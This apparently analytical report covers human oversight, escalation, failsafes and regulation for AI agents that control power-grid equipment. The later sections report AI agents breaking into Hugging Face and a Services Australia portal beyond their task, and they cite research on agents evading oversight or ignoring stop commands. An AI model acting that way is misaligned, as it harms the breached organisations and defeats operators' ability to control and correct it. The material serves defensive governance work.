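An approval gate works only if a person can receive the request, check it and answer before harm begins. Parts of a power grid have to react in a fraction of a second, so nobody could approve those actions at the time. For slower actions, there may be time to ask but nobody available to answer, such as when the control-room operator is busy with a storm and the supervisor isn't answering the phone. A utility has to prepare for both situations, because neither leaves time to work out a procedure.

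### How much time an action allows

The table compares the time available for several tasks with the time a useful check would take. The figures for feeder switching (C) and relay settings (D) come from the invented utility.

| Task | Time available | Time for a useful check | Can a person approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a short circuit | Under a second | Several seconds at best | Only by approving the relay's settings beforehand |
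| Correcting a drop in the grid's frequency | 2 seconds to start, 30 to reach full strength | Several seconds at best | Only by approving the control rules beforehand |
| Relieving an overloaded cable by switching feeders | 40 minutes | 5 minutes | Yes, if someone answers |
| Changing relay settings during planned maintenance | Days | About a day | Yes |

The frequency figures come from the German university FAU (2025), which cites European rules for the power plants that respond first when frequency falls. In Yan's experiment, people took about eight seconds to approve or refuse an ordinary office task. At that speed, the plants would start responding about six seconds late, even if the operator were already looking at the request.

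The comparison should use slow response times, not average ones. If an operator usually replies within a minute but takes 20 minutes in a storm, a gate that allows 10 minutes for a reply will fail in storms.

Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation where people are physically too slow to prevent a cascading failure, provided safeguards keep it safe. CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because AI systems can also be too slow. These positions are compatible, because automation doesn't have to use AI. A relay already cuts off short circuits automatically, and a language model that needs five seconds to reply would be no better at this than a person.

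### Decisions made in advance: load shedding

Automatic under-frequency load shedding is the best-established case of a drastic action that nobody approves at the time. Relays disconnect customers at frequencies that engineers have set in advance. North American grids run at 60 hertz (Hz). For larger companies in the north-eastern United States and parts of eastern Canada, NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* sets these stages:

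| Stage | Frequency that triggers it | Total time to disconnect customers | Share of the company's load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5 Hz | 0.3 seconds | 6.5 to 7.5% |
| 2 | 59.3 Hz | 0.3 seconds | 6.5 to 7.5% |
| 3 | 59.1 Hz | 0.3 seconds | 6.5 to 7.5% |
| 4 | 58.9 Hz | 0.3 seconds | 6.5 to 7.5% |
| 5 | 59.5 Hz | 10 seconds | 2 to 3% |

The fifth stage is for when frequency stops falling but doesn't recover. If the invented utility were in this region and using 500 MW, each of the first four stages would disconnect about 35 MW. If nothing slowed the decline, frequency would fall from the first threshold to the fourth in three seconds at 0.2 Hz per second, the rate NERC uses for testing relays.

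European grids run at 50 Hz. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017) requires continental countries to start disconnecting customers when frequency falls to 49 Hz, beginning with about 5% of national load and reaching about 45% by 48 Hz. This must take at least six steps, none larger than 10%. For Great Britain, the regulation set the start at 48.8 Hz.

A relay can disconnect customers by mistake. When a substation that supplies many electric motors loses power, the motors keep turning for a moment and generate a voltage. As they slow down, the relay measures a falling frequency, even though the wider grid may be healthy. It could then disconnect customers just before their supply returns and keep them disconnected. Engineers prevent this by blocking the relay when voltage is very low, as it usually is in this case. If they set the voltage limit too high, they could also block the relay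 in a real emergency. NERC requires grid planners to review these limits at least every five years.

Load shedding is a good precedent for operating envelopes but a poor one for letting an AI agent use its own judgement in an emergency, because the relay follows a rule that engineers wrote and can test at every frequency it might encounter. An agent could still help choose which feeders to disconnect. The required percentages refer to peak demand, and NERC acknowledges that the real shares will differ at other times. A feeder with many solar panels may even be supplying power at noon, and disconnecting it then would make the shortage worse. The agent could recommend a new list of feeders each season, and engineers would have days to check it.

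The Iberian blackout showed another limit of deciding in advance. Spain lost 727 MW of generation at 12:33:16 and another 928 MW one second later. Frequency fell to 48 Hz within the next few seconds and load shedding started in Spain and Portugal, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Blackout in Spain, Portugal started with 2,200 MW power production loss*. ENTSO-E found that load shedding could not stop the collapse because the underlying problem was excessive voltage. Load shedding disconnects customers, which generally raises voltage. ENTSO-E now recommends that load-shedding schemes also account for fast voltage changes.

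### Envelopes, backstops and a way back

An operating envelope should therefore state the conditions it was written for as well as its limits. The band for voltage setpoints (B), from 118 to 124 volts, might be written for feeders with their normal customers and working meters. After a switching job moves 900 customers to feeder 6, that feeder no longer meets those conditions, so software could narrow its band until an engineer has checked it.

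The utility also needs a safety system that works when the envelope fails. For B, a simple relay with its own voltage meter could return a transformer to a fixed setting if customers' voltage stays above 126 volts for a minute. The relay should contain no AI, and the agent should not be able to change it.

CISA recommends failsafes that return a process to conventional automation or manual control, and thresholds for triggering them. For B, the agent's computer could send a signal every 30 seconds. If three in a row did not arrive, the local controllers would return to a standard target of 120 volts. They should move half a volt at a time, or the fallback would cause the citywide jump in demand that the limits on B were meant to prevent. An attacker could trigger the fallback by blocking the signal, so the utility must be able to operate at 120 volts for days.

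An agent may keep sending its signal on time while choosing bad targets, so software should also return to 120 volts if, for instance, customers' meters show the voltage moving the wrong way after three successive changes.

### Who to call and how long to wait

Escalation needs a trigger, a named person, a deadline, another person to call and a default. For a planned switching job (C), the utility's rules might look like this:

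| Trigger | What software does at once | First call and deadline | Next call | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports low confidence in its plan | Holds the plan | Control-room operator, 10 minutes | Shift supervisor | Customers stay on their present feeder |
| Two load readings disagree | Blocks any transfer to that feeder | Control-room operator, 5 minutes | On-call network engineer | The block stays, and software assumes the higher reading |
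| A request falls outside the envelope | Refuses it | Shift supervisor, 30 minutes | On-call engineering manager | The request lapses |
| The agent's signature fails | Blocks all the agent's commands | On-call security engineer, 5 minutes | Security manager | Operators switch by hand |

Low confidence is the weakest of these triggers because a language model can be confidently wrong. Low confidence can add to the other triggers but shouldn't replace them. Software outside the agent must check for the other triggers, as it must for approvals.

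The deadline depends on how long the fallback takes:

**First person's deadline = time until harm − time for the next person − time to carry out the fallback − margin**

Suppose a cable will overheat in 40 minutes. The supervisor needs 10 minutes to answer and review the case, and moving the load by hand takes 15. With a five-minute margin, the control-room operator has 10 minutes to respond before the request goes to the supervisor. A 30-minute deadline would leave too little time to save the cable, though it might look reasonable in a policy document.

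The next person contacted should not be someone who is already busy with the same storm or whose phone depends on the same failed network. An escalation is complete only when a named person confirms that they have taken over. Software should keep trying until that happens, moving to the next name if someone doesn't confirm.

### When stopping does harm

"If in doubt, stop" can mean that the agent stops sending commands, that the equipment stays as it is, or that the equipment shuts down. A safe state is the condition engineers have chosen for equipment when control is lost or doubtful, and reaching it may require action.

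Suppose an AI agent slows a large transformer's cooling pump at night to save electricity, and then the agent fails. Switching the pump off would let the transformer overheat. Leaving it at its night speed would work only until demand rose the next afternoon. The safe state is full speed, which wastes a little electricity. A separate temperature relay can disconnect the transformer if full speed isn't enough, although that would cut off customers.

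For a feeder that serves a hospital, the safe state can change during the job. Suppose an agent moving the hospital to a neighbouring feeder closes the connecting switch, then loses contact before it can open the switch to the original feeder. The two feeders are joined, and a fault on either could cut off both. If the transfer was for planned maintenance, the local equipment should reopen the connecting switch and leave the hospital on its original supply. If the original feeder is failing, the equipment should finish the transfer. Before each job starts, the utility therefore has to specify the safe state for each step at which the job could be interrupted.

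If the hospital has already lost power, waiting for certainty also puts patients at risk. Its backup generators give the control room some time, and operators need to know how much. But they should not energise a line while a crew may be working on it. The default could be to keep that line dead, supply the hospital another way and send someone to find the crew.

### When someone claims an emergency

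A real emergency justifies acting quickly, but people often invent emergencies to get around checks. The control room can often verify the emergency faster than it can verify the caller. If a caller says that the grid is collapsing, operators can check the frequency meter in a second. If the caller says that feeder 6 is overloaded, the load readings should show it. The readings could also be false, but an impostor would then have to control the meters as well as the phone call.

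When no such evidence exists, the response should depend on what the caller asks for. Suppose an unknown caller says a child is touching a live wire and asks the control room to disconnect the line. Disconnecting it for 20 minutes might cost customers $20,000. If a child in real danger had an even chance of dying, and the utility valued preventing a death at $10 million, disconnecting would be worthwhile even if only one call in 250 were genuine. The operator should disconnect the line first and verify the call afterwards.

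If the same caller asked the control room to energise a line, acting before checking could kill someone. That request needs the full check, however urgent it sounds.

Attackers could exploit the first rule to cause blackouts, so it needs limits. The rule might allow an operator to disconnect one ordinary feeder on an unverified call, but require a second person for another feeder within the hour or for any feeder that serves a hospital. The word "urgent" in a work order should never widen the agent's permissions, but measured conditions can if engineers have approved the wider limits in advance.

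### Emergency overrides

Sometimes a genuine emergency doesn't fit the rules, and a person needs a way round them. Without an official one, staff will make their own, for instance by sharing a supervisor's password. An override for C could work as follows:

1. A control-room operator, never the agent, logs in with a hardware key and gives a reason.
2. The override removes one named requirement, such as the second approval, for two named switches.
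3. It expires after 30 minutes or when the job ends, whichever comes first.
4. Software records every command outside the operator's control and immediately alerts the shift supervisor.
5. Someone who took no part reviews the case by the next working day.

The override must not remove the physical lock that protects a crew, because a live line is just as dangerous to touch when customers face an emergency.

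Reviewers should ask whether the emergency was real and whether the ordinary process could have handled it. One override in a year of 50 switching jobs may be reasonable. Twenty would probably mean that the ordinary process is too slow, and the utility should fix that instead of blaming the operators. Nor should it punish every override that turns out to have been unnecessary, because the next operator might hesitate when a life is at risk.

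### Suspending the agent

The quickest way to stop an agent is to have the switching system reject its commands, which works even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop. Staff can then revoke its keys, shut down any sub-agents and block its network connections. They should save its logs and memory before restarting anything, since a restart may destroy evidence of what went wrong. CISA recommends logging AI systems under identities distinct from those of people and other machines, which makes it easier to find every command the agent sent.

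A revoked key doesn't stop working everywhere at once. A field controller that has lost contact with the control room may keep accepting the key until it expires, which is another reason to use short-lived credentials.

An emergency stop is useful only if someone knows it is needed. In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the technology company Hugging Face over several days. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI didn't notice until well after others had contained the attack. A utility therefore needs alarms for behaviour such as repeated refused commands by its own AI agents, and the alarms should suspend the agent automatically.

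Before suspending an agent, staff also have to know what depends on it. CISA recommends keeping an inventory of AI components and the components that rely on them. If an agent that issues switching commands also produces load forecasts or crew schedules, blocking only the commands may be safer than shutting the agent down. CISA also advises operators to agree with vendors on when operators can disable AI features in purchased equipment. Without such an agreement, a utility may discover during an incident that only the vendor can disable them.

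Operators then have to do the work by hand, with skills that may have faded. Practice should test whether they can keep up as well as whether they remember the steps. Suppose two operators can handle 12 restoration jobs an hour with the agent but only four without it. If a storm brought ten jobs an hour, the backlog would grow by six every hour without the agent. The utility would need more staff on call and a list that puts hospitals and water pumps first. A realistic exercise would switch off the agent without warning halfway through a simulated storm, leaving some jobs half finished.

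ENTSO-E's recommendations after the Iberian blackout include testing power plants' ability to start without outside electricity. Utilities should also test manual switching, because an untested fallback may fail when they first need it.

### Telling those affected

People outside the control room may also need to act. Crews have to know that the agent's last instructions may be wrong, neighbouring utilities may use the same model, and a hospital may want to start its generators. The vendor of the AI system may learn of a fault first, so the utility also depends on the vendor to report it.

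A breach of an Australian health-statistics website shows how slowly such news can travel. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and the agent broke into a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The government did not learn of the June breach until September, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported. Documents tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes, give the dates:

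| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
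| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of the incident |

Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, and at least 29 more before it sent the email. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI could have sent a short provisional warning while it investigated, then corrected any errors later.

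The recipient added to the delay. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the minister for the public service acknowledged that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, so the delay seems to have done little direct harm. On a power grid, a delay that long could leave a wrong relay setting in place all summer.

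A utility can avoid much of this by putting a 24-hour telephone number in its contract with the vendor and requiring a first warning within, say, an hour of a suspected fault that could affect equipment. The warning need only identify the system, describe what may have happened and recommend whether to suspend the agent. The control room should call back on a number from the contract before it acts on the details, since an attacker could use a fake warning to get the utility to switch off a working system. If the control room can't reach the vendor and operators can safely run the grid by hand, it should suspend the agent while it keeps trying.

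## What do laws, standards and official guidance require?

The law requires few of the checks described so far. Most binding rules for critical infrastructure predate AI agents, and most official texts on agents are voluntary. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, but its duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027.

### The first joint guide: AI in operational technology

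CISA and its partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. It is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure in any sector and creates no legal duties. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the task, govern and test it, and build in oversight and failsafes.

Under the second principle, operators should check whether an established technology already does the job before they buy an AI system. For voltage setpoints (B), the utility would have to explain why it needs a language model when conventional controllers have adjusted voltage for decades.

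The amount of oversight depends mainly on the AI system's authority. Passive systems make recommendations, which operators can put through their existing process for approving changes. Active systems directly influence control, and a problem with one can grow before anyone notices. CISA therefore recommends limiting active control without a human in the loop. Where AI updates control logic, operators can have a person step in when, for example, a sensor's reading crosses a safety threshold or conflicts with another sensor's.

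The CISA guide advises limiting active control, which still allows some, but it doesn't specify how much. The utility could therefore argue that B's operating envelope is the kind of limit CISA has in mind.

The network advice is harder to apply to an agent that sends commands. CISA prefers that OT networks push data out to AI systems without giving those systems permanent access to the network. That works for alarm summaries (A). For B and feeder switching (C), the agent needs a path to the equipment, so the utility has to run the agent inside the OT network or build a narrow, controlled route for its commands.

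CISA also recommends testing in stages, first on purpose-built test equipment, then on realistic systems with real hardware, and only then in live operation. Staff should learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or what they can see and hear. Vendors should list the AI in their products, disclose where the models run and report any sign that the AI gives improper advice.

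According to CISA, current international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and AI systems may not meet the safety standards that operational technology (OT) requires. It is also unclear whether tools that explain AI decisions are good enough for OT.

### The second joint guide: AI agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including CISA, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026, which is also voluntary. It covers agents built on language models, mainly in office IT, and refers readers to the first guide for OT, but it is also intended for operators of critical infrastructure.

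This text comes closest of the official texts to matching checks to individual actions. Under it, organisations should classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choose safeguards accordingly. Several agents should have to agree on moderate-stakes actions, though their agreement is no substitute for an independent load reading. High-stakes actions should also require a person's approval. Its examples come from office computing, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records.

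Authentication also becomes stricter as an agent's authority increases. An agent should reauthenticate before every privileged call and receive credentials for high-impact actions only when it needs them. A person should review any request to delete logs before the agent can proceed.

The Directorate recommends increasing an agent's autonomy in stages and reducing it after failures. The agent should stop and escalate by default when it is uncertain. This default suits office work better than a power grid, where stopping halfway through a transfer can do harm.

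### Can agents do only low-risk tasks?

The same guide recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An organisation that followed this literally would not need much of the guide's other advice, because its agents would never do the high-stakes work that requires a person's approval.

One explanation is that organisations need the classification to identify low-risk tasks, and need human approval in case an agent goes beyond them. This fits the Directorate's advice to prevent agents approved for low-risk tasks from moving to riskier ones on their own.

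Another reading is that the limit is temporary. The guide's conclusion recommends *beginning* with low-risk tasks and staying cautious until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. Its introduction also acknowledges that agents already support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence. This reading fits the whole text better, but after an accident an investigator could still cite the word "only" as a strict limit.

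Neither explanation settles whether to judge the risk before or after adding safeguards. Without safeguards, C can kill a repair crew member, so it can't be low-risk. With a physical lock, a second load reading and a person's approval, the remaining risk may be small. Srivastava's rule is to judge severity before taking safeguards into account, which would exclude C.

Even A might not qualify. "Non-sensitive" is a separate condition, and a city's alarms show an attacker where its grid is weak.

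### Guidance without numbers

Neither guide gives a numerical threshold for "low-risk", "moderate stakes" or "high-impact", so two utilities could put C in different classes and both claim to follow the advice.

CISA's fictional example of a model that predicts generator failures shows how this happens. The company's targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and 10% better equipment effectiveness, and data collection may use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth. False alarms, which could distract operators or cause an unnecessary shutdown, need only be "rare".

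Other infrastructure rules do use numbers, such as those for load shedding and safety integrity levels. But engineers have long records of how relays and valves fail, and nobody has a comparable record for language-model agents. A limit that suits a water pump could also be wrong for an electrical feeder. An official number without good evidence might do harm, because companies would design to meet it and stop assessing the risk.

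It would be better for each operator to set and justify its own numbers. CISA partly supports this, saying that operators should set thresholds for returning to non-AI control and know how often the AI raises false alarms compared with real ones. Neither guide recommends setting a minimum share of errors that human reviewers must catch, although approval gates depend on reviewers catching errors.

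### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The European Union (2024) adopted the AI Act as a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Most of its duties concern high-risk systems. Annex III lists these, including AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble gives water-pressure monitoring as an example of such a component. A separate provision covers high-risk AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

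An AI system used by a power company is therefore not automatically high-risk. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. The term now covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and components whose failure would endanger people or property. Systems used solely for non-safety purposes, such as user assistance, performance optimisation or automation, are excluded unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

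The exception matters for the invented utility. A vendor could describe A as user assistance and B as performance optimisation, but a summary that omits a fallen live wire can endanger someone. The Act sets no threshold for how likely the danger must be. C is the clearest candidate for the high-risk category, because an error can be fatal. The agent's draft relay settings (D) affect the equipment only indirectly, though the relay exists to keep people safe.

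The Act classifies AI systems by their intended purpose, not action by action. If one agent does all four jobs, job C could make the whole agent high-risk, including its work on alarm summaries. Using separate agents could reduce the legal burden, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends this for security reasons.

A utility can also take on a vendor's duties without meaning to. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a company becomes a system's provider, the party responsible for its design, if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A utility that connects an office assistant to SCADA could then have to design the human oversight itself. Under the July amendment, the original vendor must help by sharing known limitations and failure modes and giving access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the vendor has clearly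 specified that customers may not turn the product into a high-risk system, so vendors have a strong reason to put such a clause in their terms.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are meant to clarify the boundary, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The draft dates from May, before the amendment, so its explanation of safety components may need updating. The Commission also notes that the practical examples are not exhaustive.

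### The postponed dates

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late.

High-risk systems already in service on the start date fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. A private utility that installs its agent in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, which may affect some city-owned utilities.

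Language models change often, and it isn't clear which updates would count as significant. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to match the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context. The people responsible must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

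- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse its output; and
- stop it in a safe state.

These requirements don't mean that a person must approve every action. Nannini and colleagues explain that the type of oversight depends on the provider's risk assessment. If an action can't be undone and the remaining risk would otherwise be unacceptable, reviewing it afterwards isn't enough. On that basis, B could run unattended within its envelope, but C would need a check before the switch moves.

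The Act also sets no minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch. Even if a provider built a clear screen and a working stop button, operators could still approve half of the bad plans.

Article 7 addresses reversibility more explicitly. Its criteria for adding new uses to Annex III include how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome, and harm to health or safety never counts as easy to reverse. This fits the approach of grading effects instead of commands, but the Commission uses the criterion to decide which kinds of system to regulate. It doesn't cover how a utility should supervise an action.

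The Act's two-person rule covers only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, according to the text of Article 14 reproduced by DATUREX, a data-protection company. Police and border control are exempt where the law considers the rule disproportionate. If a substation camera matched a trespasser's face to a watch list, the utility would need two people to confirm the match, but the Act would not require a second person to approve an agent energising a line. A requirement for dual approval of switching would have to come from elsewhere, such as the industrial security standards described earlier.

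A utility that uses a high-risk system without becoming its provider has lighter duties under Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend it if it becomes dangerous.

### Does Article 14 work for agents?

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that Article 14 rests on assumptions that often fail for agents. People can intervene only if they can follow what an agent is doing, and agents may act too fast or in too many places for people to keep up. An automatic kill switch responds only to triggers that someone thought of in advance. Rolling back an action requires a safe state to return to, which may not exist.

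These objections are easier to meet in control rooms than in offices, because engineers have already defined safe states for much of the equipment, and a switching system can reject an agent's next command even if nobody understands the agent's reasoning. The objections still apply to a switching error that electrocutes someone at once, because pressing a stop button would be too late.

Gardhouse and colleagues also criticise how the Act divides duties. They argue that providers must specify oversight measures, but the companies using the system have no clear duty to set up complex ones. This is debatable, because those companies must follow the system's instructions, and Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the oversight measures. Still, effective oversight depends largely on staffing and workload in the utility's control room, and it is odd that the Act regulates these only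 indirectly.

The company that builds an agent may know too little to explain the agent's behaviour. It often uses another company's language model, and Gardhouse and colleagues find that the model's developer doesn't have to disclose enough for such an explanation.

Nannini and colleagues are more concerned that an agent might evade oversight. A language model may have learned to do so from examples in its training data, or because training rewarded it. They therefore conclude that oversight, like permission checks, has to work from outside the model.

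They also propose a way to reduce delays. While an action is waiting for approval, software would hold only the steps that depend on it and let the others continue. This could help when a storm-restoration plan covers several separate feeders, but it would do little for a single transfer, where each step depends on the one before it.

Standards bodies are drafting more detailed standards. The European draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was due for completion by the end of 2026. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. ISO/IEC 42105, a draft international guide to human oversight, would not have that legal effect. Nannini and colleagues add that the guide suits a system that presents separate outputs to a reviewer, and that it doesn't deal with groups of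 agents.

### Security rules that already bind operators

Binding security rules already apply to operators, ahead of those due in 2027. The EU's NIS2 directive, which member states put into national law, covers most medium and large energy and water companies. It requires them to take security measures in proportion to the risk, including multi-factor authentication and secured voice communications where appropriate. They must also give an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, whether or not AI caused it.

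In North America, NERC's CIP standards control access to the computer systems of the bulk electric system. For high-impact systems and many medium-impact ones, CIP-004 requires companies to train people, check their backgrounds and authorize their access according to need. CIP-005 requires multi-factor authentication when a person connects remotely.

These rules don't fit an AI agent well, because software can't undergo a criminal record check. NERC's definition of interactive remote access refers to a person and excludes communication between systems, so an agent that connects by itself may fall outside the multi-factor authentication requirement that would apply to a person doing the same job from the same place.

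Other parts of the standards do apply to agents. Companies must be able to identify and cut off vendors' remote connections, including system-to-system connections. Since April 2026, CIP-003-9 has extended similar controls to many low-impact systems. A computer counts as part of the protected system if its misuse could harm the bulk grid within 15 minutes. An agent with direct control in a large control centre would probably meet that test. The utility would then struggle to run the agent's language model in a vendor's data centre, because the standards also require control over physical access to the machine.

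The hypothetical utility only distributes power, so most of these rules don't apply to it. It could adopt them voluntarily, but it would have to write its own rule for AI agents. A sensible rule would require signed commands and short-lived credentials wherever a person would need a second login factor.

CISA's voluntary April 2026 guide to zero trust for OT is another starting point. Under zero trust, a system checks who is making a request and whether they are allowed to do what they ask, even if the request comes from inside the company's network. This works for both people and agents. A utility that follows the guide also needs a way to operate when the service that grants permission fails, or its security system could prevent operators from restoring power.

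### Safety standards and regulators

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a January 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, distinguishes AI that makes decisions within a safety system from AI that only helps engineers design one. It also covers AI outside the safety system, whether or not that AI can affect it. The report then classifies AI technology by how well engineers can assess it. Existing safety standards are enough for some AI, some needs additional methods, and no known methods would be enough for the rest.

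A language model that controlled a safety function would probably belong in that last group. Using one to draft relay settings is easier to defend, because engineers can check the settings by conventional means. The report contains no binding requirements, but ISO and IEC have been working on a technical specification, TS 22440, to set some.

Ofgem, which regulates gas and electricity in Great Britain, published *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* in May 2025. In this guidance, which covers governance, risk management and staff competence, Ofgem asks companies to take more care where AI could do more harm. The guidance adds no legal duties, but companies' licence conditions and cybersecurity obligations apply whether or not they use AI.

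Nuclear regulators from Canada, Britain and the United States published the non-binding paper *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* in September 2024. It relates the care an AI system needs to the consequences of failure and the system's autonomy. Considering the two together makes sense for other infrastructure too, because a system that advises on a dangerous process needs different checks from one that autonomously controls a harmless process.

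New York has begun auditing its utilities' use of AI. The state regulator's binding order requires twice-yearly reports but not approval gates. The reports could still help the regulator write stricter rules later, because it needs to know which agents are in use before it can set sensible limits on them.

The table compares the texts, with the binding ones first. Authority includes the system's level of autonomy.

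| Text | Binding? | Who and from when | Factors | Main requirement or advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Providers and users of high-risk systems; 2 December 2027 for Annex III | Authority and consequence | People can understand, override and stop the system |
| NIS2 | Yes, through national law | Most medium and large EU energy and water companies; already in force | Consequence | Proportionate security and a 24-hour early warning |
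| NERC's CIP standards | Yes | Companies in the North American bulk electric system; already in force | Consequence | Controlled access, with multi-factor authentication for people connecting remotely |
| New York's reporting order | Yes | The state's utilities; September 2026 | None | Report AI use twice a year |
| CISA's guide to AI in OT | No | Infrastructure operators; December 2025 | Authority and consequence | Limit active control without a human in the loop |
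| Australian Signals Directorate's guide to agents | No | Organisations that build, sell or use agents; May 2026 | Authority, consequence and reversibility | Human approval for high-impact actions; agents only for low-risk tasks |
| CISA's zero-trust guide | No | OT owners and operators; April 2026 | Authority | Check each request, wherever it comes from |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | Developers of safety systems; January 2024 | Authority | Match the safety assessment to the type and use of AI |
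| Ofgem's guidance | No | British energy companies; May 2025 | Consequence | Governance, risk management and competent staff |
| Nuclear regulators' joint paper | No | Nuclear companies and AI developers; September 2024 | Authority and consequence | More care as autonomy and possible harm increase |

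## How can an operator combine the factors into one scheme?

An operator needs a rule for deciding, from what it knows about an action, who checks the action, how they check it, and what happens if nobody does. Laws and official guides mostly leave the operator to write that rule. Researchers and industry groups have proposed several schemes, but nobody has yet shown in live operation that any of them prevents harm.

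### What the published schemes offer

Sharma and Pursiainen match four forms of human oversight to infrastructure tasks. Humans can stay out of the loop when a grid needs stabilising within milliseconds, and on the loop for predictive maintenance and steady operation. They should be in the loop when restoring service, and in command during crises such as a large-scale failure. An operator can use several forms at once and switch between them as conditions change. Under this scheme, a human would be on the loop for the utility's voltage adjustments (B) and in the loop for its feeder switching (C).

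The paper lists factors to consider, including risk, response time and mental workload, but gives no method for weighing them. Its examples for each sector mostly concern robots, such as drones that inspect transmission towers, so they are little help with software that sends switching commands.

Srivastava's R-BED is more exact. It assigns one of four monitoring tiers based on five judgements: how severe the harm could be, how widely it could spread, how well the safeguards have been tested, how current the evidence is, and whether anyone would detect a failure in time. An organisation works through six rules in order, and the first that fits decides the tier. Anyone who disagrees with a tier can see which rule produced it.

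The list has a flaw, though. An irreversible action that could do moderate harm to a few people goes into the second-strictest tier if it has verified safeguards, current evidence and fast detection. The same action goes into the third tier if its safeguards are weak, so a utility could reduce monitoring by neglecting its safeguards. Srivastava presumably intends the opposite, and one more rule would fix the flaw.

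*Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), from Idaho National Laboratory, gives utilities a form for rating the risk of a proposed AI use. A team scores the use from 0 to 5 in each of nine categories, such as safety, outage duration and reputation, then adds up the scores. A total of up to 15 means low risk, 16 to 30 medium and 31 to 45 high. Medium and high totals require a deeper analysis of how the system could fail.

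The workbook also describes a utility that followed its steps. The team found that its data were scattered across several systems and that company agreements didn't cover its planned use of ChatGPT. It fixed both problems and finished a proof of concept on schedule. The example suggests the workbook helps teams plan projects, but it doesn't show that the scores predict harm.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) is developing *SAFERai.power*, a scheme for the whole industry that will sort AI uses by factors including consequence, autonomy, access to other systems and permission to change them. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, more than 25 organisations have joined as founding members, including NERC and the grid operator PJM. EPRI plans pilots in the first year and a full toolkit in 2028. It will collect evidence about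 the vendor's product separately from evidence about the utility's own installation, because a sound product can still be dangerous if it is installed with the wrong permissions.

| Scheme | Inputs | Output | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Pursiainen | Task, risk, consequence, response time, workload | One of four oversight modes | A conceptual argument |
| Srivastava | Severity, reach, safeguards, evidence, detection | One of four monitoring tiers | A worked example with invented data |
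| Jones and colleagues | Nine consequence scores | Low, medium or high risk | One utility's experience of planning a project |
| EPRI | Consequence, autonomy, access, permission to make changes | Tiers, still in development | Pilots planned |

### Adding, multiplying or taking the worst score

Suppose the utility scores each action from 0 to 3 for authority, consequence and irreversibility, in that order. An engineer scores relay settings (D) as (1, 3, 0), because the agent only writes a draft, a wrong setting could kill someone, and anyone can delete the draft. The zero is wrong because a death is permanent, but someone thinking about the file rather than its effects could easily make this mistake, so a good scheme should still require adequate authentication and oversight when it happens.

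The engineer scores a version of feeder switching as (2, 2, 1) because the agent acts within limits, an error could cut off thousands of customers, and software can reconnect them automatically.

| Rule | Relay settings (1, 3, 0) | Feeder switching (2, 2, 1) | Which gets more checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 4 | 5 | Feeder switching |
| Multiply the scores | 0 | 4 | Feeder switching |
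| Take the worst score | 3 | 2 | Relay settings |

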